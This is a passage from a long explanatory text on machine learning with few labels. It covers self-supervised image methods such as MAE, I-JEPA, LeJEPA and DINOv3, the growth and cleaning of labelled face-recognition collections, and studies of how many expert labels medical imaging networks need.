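The patch embeddings may still change, as long as similar patches stay similar. On a segmentation test with 150 categories, mean IoU rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%.

*HERO* (2026) applies the same remedy to tissue slides. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the remedy's benefits depended on the size of the network and on which network's embeddings served as the reference. In a comparison of small networks, *CODI* (2026), another form of self-distillation, beat Gram anchoring by 1.2 points of mean IoU when both started from DINOv2, and by 2.9 points when *CODI* trained from scratch.

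### Predicting the hidden parts of an image

A masked autoencoder (MAE), a method introduced in 2021, learns by predicting hidden parts of an image. It divides the image into patches, say 196, and hides three quarters of them. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches, and a small decoder predicts the pixels of the other 147. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The network can't copy the hidden pixels because it never receives them, and hiding so many patches makes it harder to fill a gap by blending the colours around it.

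MAE still has to predict pixels, including ones that carry no useful information. Ultrasound images, for example, are full of speckle, a random grain that the scanner produces. Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretext Matters* that predicting pixels makes a network use much of its capacity to model this noise.

I-JEPA (2023) hides parts of the image too, but predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels. One network processes the visible region, and a predictor estimates the embedding that a slowly changing teacher gives to each hidden block. The loss is the distance between the predicted embedding and the teacher's. The predictor therefore doesn't have to predict speckle that the teacher leaves out of its embedding. Like BYOL, I-JEPA relies on the predictor and the slow teacher together to prevent collapse. Unlike SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, it does not need hand-chosen image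 changes.

Balestriero and LeCun wanted to replace these safeguards with a rule that makes collapse costly. Their method, LeJEPA, does use altered copies, usually two large crops and six small ones. Its loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The prediction loss is the average squared distance between the embedding of each crop and the mean embedding of the large crops. SIGReg checks how the embeddings of a whole batch are spread out:

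1. The program picks a random direction in the space of embeddings.
2. It measures how far each image's embedding lies along that direction, which gives one number per image.
3. It compares the distribution of these numbers with a standard bell curve, and the loss grows with the mismatch.
4. It repeats this for many directions, often about a thousand, and picks new ones at the next training step.

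SIGReg detects total collapse, where every image has the same embedding, because the numbers then form a single spike in every direction rather than a bell curve. It also detects partial collapse, where embeddings differ in only a few directions. The bell curve is the same in all directions because nobody knows in advance which task the network will serve. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under their assumptions, this shape gives the lowest error across possible tasks. With λ at about 0.05, training worked without a predictor or a slow teacher.

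LeJEPA may also reduce the number of labels needed for validation. With most methods, the training loss poorly predicts how useful the embeddings are, so developers compare networks on labelled images. LeJEPA's loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, and almost 0.99 after a correction for the choice of λ. Developers could therefore use the loss to choose between networks without labels, although they would still need labels to measure the final network's accuracy.

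### Clusters, pseudo-labels and consistency

Clustering can also supply a training target. DeepCluster (2018), as Grill and colleagues describe it, groups images by their current embeddings, trains the network to predict each image's group number, and then regroups the images using the improved embeddings. Putting every image in one group would make the prediction trivial, so such methods need a rule that spreads images across groups. DINOv3's rule divides the images in each batch roughly equally among the groups. This could be awkward in an archive where 95% of the X-rays are normal, since the normal ones would have to fill many groups.

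Semi-supervised methods use a few labels from the start. In pseudo-labelling, a network trains on the labelled images, labels the others itself, and then learns from the labels it is most confident about. Consistency training instead requires the network to give the same answer for an image before and after a change. The loss is

loss = loss on labelled images + λ × difference between the answers for two versions of each unlabelled image

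A network that gave every image the same answer would be perfectly consistent, but it would do badly on the labelled images, so the few labels prevent this collapse. Grill and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which they removed the predictor from their method. The result closely resembled Mean Teacher, an established consistency method, without its labelled part, and it collapsed.

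FixMatch (2020) combines pseudo-labelling with consistency training. The survey *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (Chen, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) classes it as a consistency method that relies on strong image changes. Suppose a radiologist has labelled 200 X-rays and left 9,800 unlabelled. Given a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled X-ray, the network assigns a probability of 0.97 to fluid. This exceeds the threshold, typically 0.95, so "fluid" becomes the pseudo-label. The network is then trained to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. If it assigns fluid a probability of 0.70 there, the loss is −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36. An X-ray with a probability of 0.60 adds nothing to the loss for now, but may do so later if the network becomes more certain.

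The threshold removes only low-confidence mistakes. If the network labels a certain kind of old scar as fluid with high confidence, FixMatch will train it to do so with even higher confidence. Pseudo-labels therefore carry the same risk of systematic errors as BiomedCLIP's labels.

### How labels return at the end

A network trained without labels produces embeddings, and somebody still has to connect these with names such as "fluid". The simplest way is nearest neighbours, which needs no further training. For a new X-ray, the program finds, say, the five labelled X-rays with the most similar embeddings and takes the majority label. A hospital can also train only a new last layer, known as a linear classifier, or fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning lets the embeddings adapt to the task but makes overfitting more likely when labels are few.

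Researchers usually compare methods by the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet. These are the best results that the main studies report for each method:

| Method | Date | Weights | Images in pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | February 2020 | 375 million | 1.28 million | 76.5% |
| BYOL | June 2020 | 250 million | 1.28 million | 79.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 87.3% |
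| DINOv3 | August 2025 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 88.4% |
| LeJEPA | November 2025 | about 630 million | 1.28 million | 79% |

Networks pretrained with labels or captions scored only slightly higher than DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues list 89.3% for the best network trained on images with captions, and 89.5% for a supervised network with 22 billion weights, although the second figure comes from a slightly different test. DINOv3 was clearly better at segmentation, with a mean IoU of 55.9%, against 42.7% for the best network trained only with captions.

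LeJEPA's figure is lower partly because it was trained on far fewer images. Across eight other image collections, with ten labelled images per category, a LeJEPA network averaged 61.0%. An I-JEPA network twice its size, trained for three times as many passes through ImageNet, averaged 60.5%, and an improved version of I-JEPA scored 62.9%. Balestriero and LeCun also pretrained small networks directly on galaxy images. With one labelled image per type of galaxy, the best of them reached 31.1%, compared with 30.2% for a small DINOv3 network trained on a far larger collection of ordinary pictures.

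All the accuracies in the table depend on labels, because the linear classifier was trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet labels. They measure the quality of the embeddings and don't show how few labels would be enough. People also influenced which images the networks were trained on. SimCLR, BYOL and LeJEPA learned from ImageNet photographs, which people had selected to show particular objects. DINOv3's developers mixed in ImageNet images without their labels and searched for pictures similar to those in existing collections. In a shorter training run, accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% with the raw Instagram images and 87.2% with this selection. On a test of plant and animal species, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 87.0%.

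Hiding most of the labels is a better test of label efficiency. Chen and colleagues (SimCLR) and Grill and colleagues (BYOL) kept only 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 per category, in one test and 10% in another. The table gives the share of photographs for which the right category was among the network's five best guesses. All the networks in the table have the same standard design.

| Training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
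|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| Pseudo-labels | 51.6% | 82.4% |
| FixMatch | not reported | 89.1% |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| BYOL, then fine-tuning | 78.4% | 89.0% |

With 1% of the labels, BYOL came within two percentage points of the accuracy that ordinary training achieved with 10%, so it needed almost 90% fewer labels. This advantage disappeared when all the labels were available. BYOL's best guess was then right for 77.7% of photographs, compared with 76.5% to 78.9% for supervised training alone, depending on how carefully researchers had tuned it. The test doesn't show whether a similar reduction is possible for medical images, because its photographs came from the same collection as those used in pretraining.

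### What image changes teach a network to ignore

SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and LeJEPA all train a network to give similar embeddings to an image before and after certain changes. By choosing the changes, a developer decides what the network should ignore. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring. But blurring a medical image can erase a hairline fracture, and changing the brightness can hide the unusually bright liver that suggests too much fat. Flipping a chest X-ray makes a normal heart appear on the wrong side of the body, as it does in a rare condition.

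Cropping can be just as harmful. Suppose each random crop of an X-ray has an even chance of containing a small nodule. In half of all pairs, one crop will show the nodule and the other will not. The loss is lowest if the network gives both crops the same embedding, which encourages it to ignore the nodule. In supervised training, the developer would notice if cropping removed nodules, because the labels would become harder to predict, but without labels the loss may be very low despite the problem.

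Chen and colleagues measured this loss of information in SimCLR. They added random rotations to the changes made to the images, then tested whether another network could identify the rotation from SimCLR's outputs. Using the output of the projection head, it was right 25.6% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four angles. Accuracy rose to 67.6% with the embedding just before the head. Much of the information was therefore lost in the head, which helps to explain why discarding the head improved accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten points. The embedding may keep some of the detail that the network was trained to ignore.

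Methods also differ in how much they depend on the changes. When Grill and colleagues used only random crops, with no colour changes or blur, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3% for SimCLR and from 72.5% to 59.4% for BYOL. So a hospital that removes a risky change from SimCLR may bring back the shortcut it was meant to block.

In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić and colleagues compared three of the methods on medical images. They pretrained small networks of the same type with MAE, DINOv3 (without Gram anchoring) and I-JEPA, using either 4.7 million ultrasound frames or more than 5 million patches from 9,498 tissue slides. They then froze the networks and, for ultrasound, trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. For the slides, they trained a small network that combined many patches into one answer per slide or patient. The table shows the AUC on seven of the 13 tasks.

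| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver (ultrasound) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Thyroid tumours (ultrasound) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gallbladder lesions (ultrasound) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Type of lung cancer (slides) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Type of ovarian cancer (slides) | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Type of breast cancer (slides) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Grade of prostate cancer (slides) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

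DINOv3 scored higher than I-JEPA on five of the eight ultrasound tasks, but never by more than 0.03. It did much worse on fatty liver, which is identified by the texture of the whole organ. A radiologist who looked at maps of what influenced each network found that DINOv3's maps concentrated on the kidney and on sharp edges, while I-JEPA's also covered the liver. DINOv3 scored higher on all five tissue-slide tasks. Two pathologists, who did not know which method had produced which map, found that DINOv3's maps picked out nuclei and glands, while I-JEPA's mostly separated tissue from empty space.

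Ivezić and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's approach suits diseases that show in small local details, while I-JEPA's suits diseases that show in the structure of a whole organ. The ultrasound results fit this conclusion reasonably well. The slide results are harder to interpret because I-JEPA's AUC was only just above 0.5 on three of the five tasks. The researchers mostly used each method's default settings, so I-JEPA may simply have trained badly on tissue, although adding SIGReg did not help.

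The study compared whole methods, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the image changes. However, DINOv3 crops and recolours its images and still did best on every slide task, so changes designed for photographs are not always harmful in medicine. One likely reason is that a patch of tumour contains many similar cells, so a crop that removes some still shows others, whereas cropping an X-ray may remove the only nodule.

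The ranking may change again with another kind of scan. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on 58,781 brain scans from 8,769 people and tested them on tasks such as detecting Alzheimer's disease and grading tumours. Rebuilding hidden parts of the scan, as MAE does, generally worked better than the basic form of predicting embeddings, the reverse of the ultrasound result. A hospital choosing between these methods for a new kind of image will therefore probably have to test them on scans its own experts have labelled.

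## Why could face recognition get millions of labels, and can it do without them?

In face recognition, a photograph's label is the identity of the person in it. Names and photographs already appear together on web pages, in film databases and on social networks, so finding labels rarely takes a specialist, and developers could collect millions of them. Their experiments show how far supervised learning can go when labels are plentiful, and set a high standard for methods that try to learn about faces without names.

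### Names that come with photographs

The table shows how training sets grew. Most of the figures come from a list by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*.

| Training set | Year | Images | People | Images per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace (Facebook) | 2014 | 4.4 million | 4,000 | 1,100 |
| VGG-Face (University of Oxford) | 2015 | 2.6 million | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| FaceNet (Google) | 2015 | about 200 million | 8 million | 25 |
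| Facebook's second set | 2015 | 500 million | 10 million | 50 |
| MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft) | 2016 | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 |
| WebFace260M | 2021 | 260 million | 4 million | 65 |
| WebFace42M (the same set, cleaned) | 2021 | 42 million | 2 million | 21 |

FaceNet's training set had two thousand times as many people as DeepFace's, but only 25 images per person instead of 1,100. Adding new people usually helps more than adding photographs of people already in the set, as long as each new person appears at least twice.

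Google and Facebook kept their collections private. To build a public one, Zhu and colleagues started with about 1 million names from Freebase (a database of general facts) and 3 million from the film database IMDB. A program entered each name into Google's image search, downloaded 25 to 200 pictures per person, and used the name as the label for the largest face in each picture.

This is weak supervision, and many of the labels are wrong. A search for an actor also returns pictures of co-stars, and two people may share a name. In MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft collected in a similar way, about half the labels were wrong. Correcting them by hand is slow. For another collection, IMDB-Face, 50 people worked for a month to produce 1.7 million clean images, so the same team would need about two years for 42 million. Zhu and colleagues instead cleaned their labels with a trained network, which was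 possible because such networks can compare faces they have never seen.

### How a network learns to recognise strangers

A face recognition network can recognise people who were not in its training set, because it learns to compare faces rather than to name them. A network that detects fluid on X-rays, by contrast, needs labelled examples of fractures before it can detect those too.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each face into an embedding of 128 numbers. Training uses three photographs at a time: an anchor A, another photograph P of the same person, and a photograph N of somebody else. The triplet loss is

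loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 0.2)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings, which can range from 0 to 4. If d(A, P) = 0.6 and d(A, N) = 0.7, the loss is 0.1, although the matching pair is already closer. The loss reaches zero once the other person's photograph is at least 0.2 further away than the matching one.

Most triplets are too easy to teach the network anything, so the program looks for difficult ones. The most difficult triplets, in which N is closer to A than P is, can cause the network to collapse, meaning that it gives every face the same embedding. These triplets have a loss above 0.2, and collapse reduces it to exactly 0.2. Schroff and colleagues therefore chose photographs of other people that were further from A than P was, but by less than 0.2.

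Later systems mostly use margin losses, which compare a face with everybody in the training set. For each of these people, the network learns a centre, a list of numbers that represents the person. In CosFace, a common version,

loss = −ln [ exp(s(c − m)) / (exp(s(c − m)) + sum of exp(s × c′) over all other people) ]

Here c is the cosine between the face's embedding and the correct centre, c′ is the cosine with another person's centre, m is the margin and s is a scaling factor. Suppose c = 0.7, two other people have c′ = 0.5 and 0.1, and s = 10. Without a margin, the loss is only 0.13, because the face is already closest to the correct centre. With a margin of 0.35, the loss is 1.72, so training continues to pull the face towards its own centre and away from the others. ArcFace, another common version, applies the margin to the angle instead of the cosine.

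To separate millions of people, a network has to find features that differ between people but stay the same when someone turns their head, ages or steps into the shade. These features also distinguish people who weren't in the training data. After training, the developer discards the centres. The system adds a new person by storing the embedding of one photograph, and reports a match when a later photograph's embedding is close enough to it.

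Schroff and colleagues' FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One large labelled set can therefore serve every later user of the system, while a hospital usually needs new expert labels for each new disease.

### How a network can clean its own labels

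Zhu and colleagues cleaned their 260 million images in repeated rounds of self-training:

1. They trained a first network, the teacher, on 5.8 million images from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.
2. The teacher computed an embedding for every face in the new collection.
3. Among the pictures found for each name, a clustering program kept only the largest group of similar faces, on the assumption that it showed the right person.
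4. The program compared the average embeddings of different names. If their cosine was above 0.7, it merged the two sets of pictures, because they probably showed one person. If it was between 0.5 and 0.7, the program deleted the smaller set.
5. A new network, the student, trained on the remaining images. It then became the teacher, and the cleaning began again from the original 260 million.

After three rounds of cleaning and the removal of duplicates and of people who appear in common test sets, 42 million images of 2 million people remained. Zhu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of these labels are wrong.

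They also trained the same type of network on the output of each round and tested it on IJB-C, a mixture of celebrity photographs and video frames. The score is the share of matching pairs that the network accepts when its threshold also accepts 1 in 10,000 non-matching pairs. It rose from 97.28% after the first round to 97.70% after the third, and a fourth round did not improve it. With a much smaller network as teacher and student, the cleaned images gave a score of only 95.82%.

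Self-training therefore needed existing labels to produce more. The first teacher had learned from labelled faces, and every picture came with a name from the search. The method also favours photographs that the teacher already rates as similar, so it may discard some of the most informative ones, such as a childhood picture of an actor.

### What happens with fewer labelled faces

Schroff and colleagues trained a small version of FaceNet on different numbers of images. The table gives the share of matching pairs it missed with its threshold set to accept 1 in 1,000 non-matching pairs.

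| Training images | Matching pairs missed |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 23.7% |
| 26 million | 14.9% |
| 52 million | 14.9% |
| 260 million | 13.8% |

The first tenfold increase in training images removed 37% of the misses and the second only 7%. (The paper's text gives the first reduction as 60%, which does not match its table.) The power-law exponent b fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The miss rate seems to have reached a floor, though a larger network might have kept improving, and every version trained for 700 hours regardless of how many images it had.

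In *Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), Yaniv Taigman and colleagues at Facebook also found that accuracy could level off as they added training examples. They made further progress by searching for people who look alike instead of selecting people at random, which gave the network harder comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues trained a larger network with ArcFace on about 10%, 30% and 100% of WebFace42M. They evaluated it on IJB-C and on their own new test, which used a stricter threshold that let through only 1 in 100,000 non-matching pairs. The last two columns of the table show the misses on the new test, first for ordinary photographs and then for pairs in which one person wears a mask.

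| Training images | IJB-C | New test | New test, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.2% | 10.4% | 71.0% |
| 12 million | 2.5% | 4.8% | 56.5% |
| 42 million | 2.3% | 3.0% | 47.3% |

Increasing the training set from 12 to 42 million images removed 9% of the misses on IJB-C, but 38% on the new test. Whether face recognition has enough labels therefore depends on how difficult the comparisons are and how serious a false match is.

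Wrong test labels may explain part of the remaining error. Zhu and colleagues suspect that IJB-C contains some, and they built their own test from celebrities the annotators already knew. On LFW, FaceNet rejected 13 pairs labelled as the same person, and five of those labels were wrong.

### Error rates in NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares face recognition programs on photographs that developers mostly cannot see in advance. NIST's report *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. Accuracy had improved greatly since 2013, as developers adopted deep networks. According to NIST (2020), programs from at least 30 developers had outperformed the best program from late 2013.

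In NIST's identification test, a program searches a database for the person in a photograph. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in the July 2024 results, the program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the database. The threshold was set so that 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the database produced a false match. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that its program was among the top performers in NIST's latest identification benchmark.

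NIST also tests verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Zhu and colleagues entered a network trained on WebFace42M, which ranked third among 430 entries in NIST figures that they date to October 2020. The table compares the network's misses with the fewest among the top ten entries.

| Photographs | False matches allowed | Lowest miss rate | WebFace42M network |
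|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Police photographs taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Photographs taken at borders | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.64% | 0.88% |
| Photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions | 1 in 100,000 | 2.93% | 3.03% |

So a public collection with automatically cleaned labels was enough to compete with companies that had private collections. In the last row, the ten leading entries all missed between 2.9% and 3.4% of the pairs, though their results differed much more on other photographs. Some of those pairs may have wrong labels, or photographs too poor for any program to recognise.

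Face recognition is much less accurate when part of the face is covered. On Zhu and colleagues' own test, masks raised the miss rate from 3.0% to 47.3%. Using a program to add artificial masks to the training photographs reduced it to 33.9%. This required no new labels, because each photograph still shows the same person after the mask is added.

Accuracy also depends on the composition of the training set. A network trained on 4 million WebFace images missed 17.1% of matching image pairs for women and 8.9% for men. Training on a subset balanced by race and gender lowered these rates to 13.3% and 8.3%, which narrowed the gap between women and men from 8.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

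### Withdrawn collections and legal limits

Labels were easy to collect partly because developers did not ask the people in the photographs for permission. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in 2019, after criticism that the people in it had not consented, and the University of Washington withdrew MegaFace, another large public collection, in 2020. Versions of MS-Celeb-1M remained in use. The first teacher model for WebFace42M was trained on one version, and researchers were still publishing results from another in 2024. Zhu and colleagues give access to their own collection only to research groups that sign a licence.

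Laws also limit the collection of face data. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of a person's face. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this act. In 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

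Training without names would not remove all these obstacles, because an unlabelled photograph still shows an identifiable person. It would mainly help developers who are legally allowed to use a collection of faces but do not know who the people in it are.

### Learning from faces without names

Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and DINO teach a network to match altered copies of one photograph, but face recognition requires matching different photographs of one person, perhaps taken years apart. Without name labels, the network needs some other evidence that two photographs show the same person.

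Video provides evidence of whether two faces match, without manual labels. A face that a program follows from one frame to the next belongs to one person, while two faces in the same frame almost always belong to different people. Datta, Sharma and Jawahar (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Face Representations*, applied these two rules to 850 YouTube videos totalling about 70 hours. They obtained 5 million pairs, half matching and half not, and trained a network to put matching faces close together and non-matching faces further apart.

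The network was right on 71.5% of LFW pairs, while FaceNet had reached 99.63% three years earlier. A network with random weights scored 60.5%, and an older method based on hand-designed features scored 64.6%. Datta and colleagues also report that their network beat the supervised VGG-Face network, which scored 62.4% after they shrank the test images to 64 × 64 pixels to imitate low-quality video. However, VGG-Face scored just 62.6% at 128 × 128 pixels, a size that should lose little detail because the average LFW face is 113 pixels wide. Something other than lost detail probably lowered its score, so the comparison is weak evidence that face recognition can do without labels.

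The video method's 5 million pairs came from only 1,904 face tracks, so they showed far fewer people than the large labelled collections. Both faces in each matching pair also came from the same stretch of video, so the pairs cannot teach a network how a face changes over ten years.

Clustering can connect photographs taken at different times, but it needs good embeddings. RoyChowdhury, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Face Recognition by Clustering Unlabeled Faces in the Wild*, first trained a network on 505,000 labelled images from MS-Celeb-1M. They used its embeddings to sort another 467,000 images into clusters, treated each cluster as a person, and trained a new network on both sets. On IJB-A, an earlier relative of IJB-C, the share of matching pairs accepted rose from 80.2% to 87.6% when 1 in 1,000 non-matching pairs was also accepted. Training with the true names for the second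 set gave 89.5%, so the clusters provided about 80% of the improvement that real labels did.

They also tried the method with 4.7 million labelled images. Adding 3.7 million unlabelled ones raised the score from 92.8% to 94.9%, and from 80.7% to 92.3% at a threshold ten times stricter. Smaller additions helped less. So unlabelled faces can still help when labels are plentiful, but it may take almost as many unlabelled images as labelled ones.

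Clustering makes mistakes that real names would avoid. The 3.7 million images showed about 150,000 people, but the program divided them into about 720,000 clusters. Training then treats photographs of the same person in different clusters as photographs of different people. The same happens when somebody appears in both the labelled and the unlabelled set. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reduced these problems by removing faces that the first network already appeared to recognise, and by giving less weight to doubtful cluster assignments.

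They got their unlabelled images by hiding people's names in existing face recognition collections. These collections contained many photographs of each person, which made them well suited to clustering. A random collection of faces from the internet might show most people only once.

Shi and Jain (2020), in *Boosting Unconstrained Face Recognition with Auxiliary Unlabeled Data*, used such single photographs alongside 3.9 million labelled celebrity images. The unlabelled set was about 70,000 faces from WiderFace, a much more varied collection made to train face detection programs. One extra network was trained to tell from an embedding whether it came from a labelled or an unlabelled image, and the recognition network was trained to produce embeddings that made this impossible. Another network altered labelled photographs to resemble the unlabelled ones, for example by blurring them, while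 keeping the person recognisable. The altered photographs kept their original labels, so the system could learn from poor images without anyone labelling them.

On a test with surveillance video of 202 people, the right person came first in 59.3% of searches, up from 53.2%. In a separate comparison on the same kind of video, the 70,000 unlabelled faces helped more than an extra 3 million labelled faces did. Unlabelled celebrity photographs barely helped, because they resembled the labelled set. The result shows the value of variety, but every version still used at least half a million labelled images to learn to tell people apart.

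In *LAFS*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing without names. They pretrained a version of DINO on 1 million photographs of different people, giving the teacher network small patches around 196 points on each face and the student network only 36 of those patches. With no further training, the model was right on 75.2% of LFW pairs. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when they fine-tuned it with CosFace, treating each photograph as a separate person. The same CosFace training without pretraining gave 50%, no better than guessing.

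They also fine-tuned the network on parts of a labelled WebFace collection with 4 million images of 200,000 people. The table shows the share of matching pairs accepted on IJB-C when 1 in 10,000 non-matching pairs is wrongly accepted. The second column gives the best result among the networks trained from scratch.

| Labelled images used | From scratch | LAFS, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people, one photograph each | 15.4% | 37.9% |
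| 1% of people, all photographs | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| 10% of people, one photograph each | 28.8% | 52.0% |
| 10% of people, all photographs | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| All people and photographs | 97.4% | 97.6% |

Pretraining helped a lot when labels were few, but it didn't fully make up for the missing ones. With labels for 1% of the people, it closed about half the gap between training from scratch on that 1% and training from scratch on 10%. With all the labels, it improved the result by only 0.15 percentage points.

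Names had also influenced the pretraining. The network that located the 196 points had been trained on a labelled face recognition task. This probably made little difference, because ordinary DINO, which doesn't use that network, scored almost as well (37.5% and 79.0% in the first two rows). The million unlabelled photographs came from WebFace42M, whose creators had already used names to help remove bad images. The researchers then used the identity labels to select one photograph per person, which a developer without such labels could not do.

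### Chimpanzees, whose names are not on the web

Researchers can't get named photographs of wild chimpanzees from a search engine, because only specialists who know the animals can tell them apart. The largest carefully labelled chimpanzee face collections contain a few dozen individuals. *Self-Supervised Learning on Camera Trap Footage Yields a Strong Universal Face Embedder* (Iashin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a network on video without using any names. Much of the footage came from camera traps, which start recording when an animal moves in front of them.

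They first trained a program to find chimpanzee faces, using about 2,000 frames on which people had drawn boxes around the faces, a task that requires no knowledge of the individual animals. The program extracted about 630,000 face images from the camera-trap footage. The researchers added about 335,000 from a video archive of wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, discarding the chimpanzees' names, and trained a network from scratch on the whole set with DINOv2. They compared it with supervised animal-recognition networks on images of other chimpanzees from the Bossou archive and on PetFace, a collection of mostly clear portraits. Identification means finding the right individual among labelled images, and verification means deciding whether two images show the same individual.

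| Test | Best supervised network | SimCLR | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, Bossou (accuracy) | 56.7% | 62.1% | 82.2% |
| Identification, PetFace (accuracy) | 49.4% | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| Verification, Bossou (AUC) | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.742 |
| Verification, PetFace (AUC) | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.763 |

DINOv2 did best in three of the four tests, but the study does not show that training without labels beats training with them on the same images. The supervised networks were trained on other collections, two of which covered many species. About a third of the DINOv2 network's training images came from the same archive as the Bossou test. A smaller DINOv2 network scored 78.1% on Bossou identification with these images in its training set and 74.6% without them, so training on the archive explains only a small part of the advantage. Training on wild footage in general may explain much more,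 since the supervised networks did better on the portraits.

On wild footage, the unsupervised network was clearly better than existing networks, which are the practical alternative for a biologist. But it still needed experts. To identify a chimpanzee at Bossou, the program compared its face with 3,150 images of nine individuals, which somebody who knew the animals had to label.

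## How many expert labels does a medical image system need?

A supervised medical imaging network needs anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands of expert labels. In the studies below, 45 labelled images were enough to teach a network to tell a chest X-ray from an abdominal one, while a network that detects diabetic eye disease kept improving up to about 50,000 images. Several of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but none had learned from unlabelled medical images. Doing so might further reduce the number of labels needed.

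### Studies that varied the number of labels

In *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning system*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) trained a network to recognise which of six body parts a CT slice shows. They repeated the training ten times for most training set sizes and tested the networks on 6,000 other slices.

| Labelled images per body part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0% |
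| 10 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 51.5% |
| 50 | 77.2% |
| 100 | 89.7% |
| 200 | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 97.3% |

Guessing would be right one time in six. With five images per body part, the network did worse than that because an answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 95%.

The researchers fitted a power law with no lower limit on error to the first six results. It predicted 98% accuracy at 1,000 images per body part, close to the measured value, and 99.5% at 4,092. The second prediction was probably too high, because the error fell only from 4.33% to 2.75% between 200 and 1,000 images. If each fivefold increase in images kept cutting the error by the same proportion, reaching 99.5% accuracy would take about 420,000 images per body part.

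Grading diabetic retinopathy requires a specialist, unlike recognising a body part. In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and can eventually cause blindness. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues collected 128,175 photographs of the retina and paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade them. Each photograph received between three and seven grades. They trained a network to detect "referable" disease, which is serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. Its AUC was 0.991 on one test set and 0.990 on another.

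Gulshan and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of the collection. They set each network's threshold to catch 97% of referable cases and measured its specificity, the share of eyes without referable disease that it leaves unflagged. The table gives each specificity as a percentage of that of the network trained on all the images. The values come from a later review, *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*.

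| Training images | Relative specificity |
|---|---|
| 207 | 38% |
| 2,073 | 61% |
| 10,369 | 77% |
| 20,739 | 86% |
| 31,109 | 91% |
| 41,479 | 98% |
| 51,849 | 100% |
| 62,218 | 96% |
| 103,698 | 100% |

Gulshan and colleagues put the plateau at around 60,000 images, about 17,000 of which showed referable disease. The dip to 96% suggests that chance alone can shift these results by a few percentage points, so the plateau may start closer to 40,000 images.

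For chest X-rays, performance levelled off with fewer labels. In *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues (2018) trained networks to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, using labels that radiologists had recorded when they first read the images. The AUC was 0.84 with 2,000 training X-rays, 0.95 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 200,000. The last difference was not statistically significant, although a small improvement could easily go undetected with a test set of 533 images.

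*How much data do I need?* (2023) found the same pattern, a steep rise followed by diminishing returns, in twelve datasets, six of them medical. It also suggests that Sun and colleagues did not see the steep part in their study of 300 million web images because their smallest subset already contained ten million. More recent work tries to forecast the plateau before anyone pays for the labels. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) did this using about 50 chest X-rays.

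### Why some tasks need more labels than others

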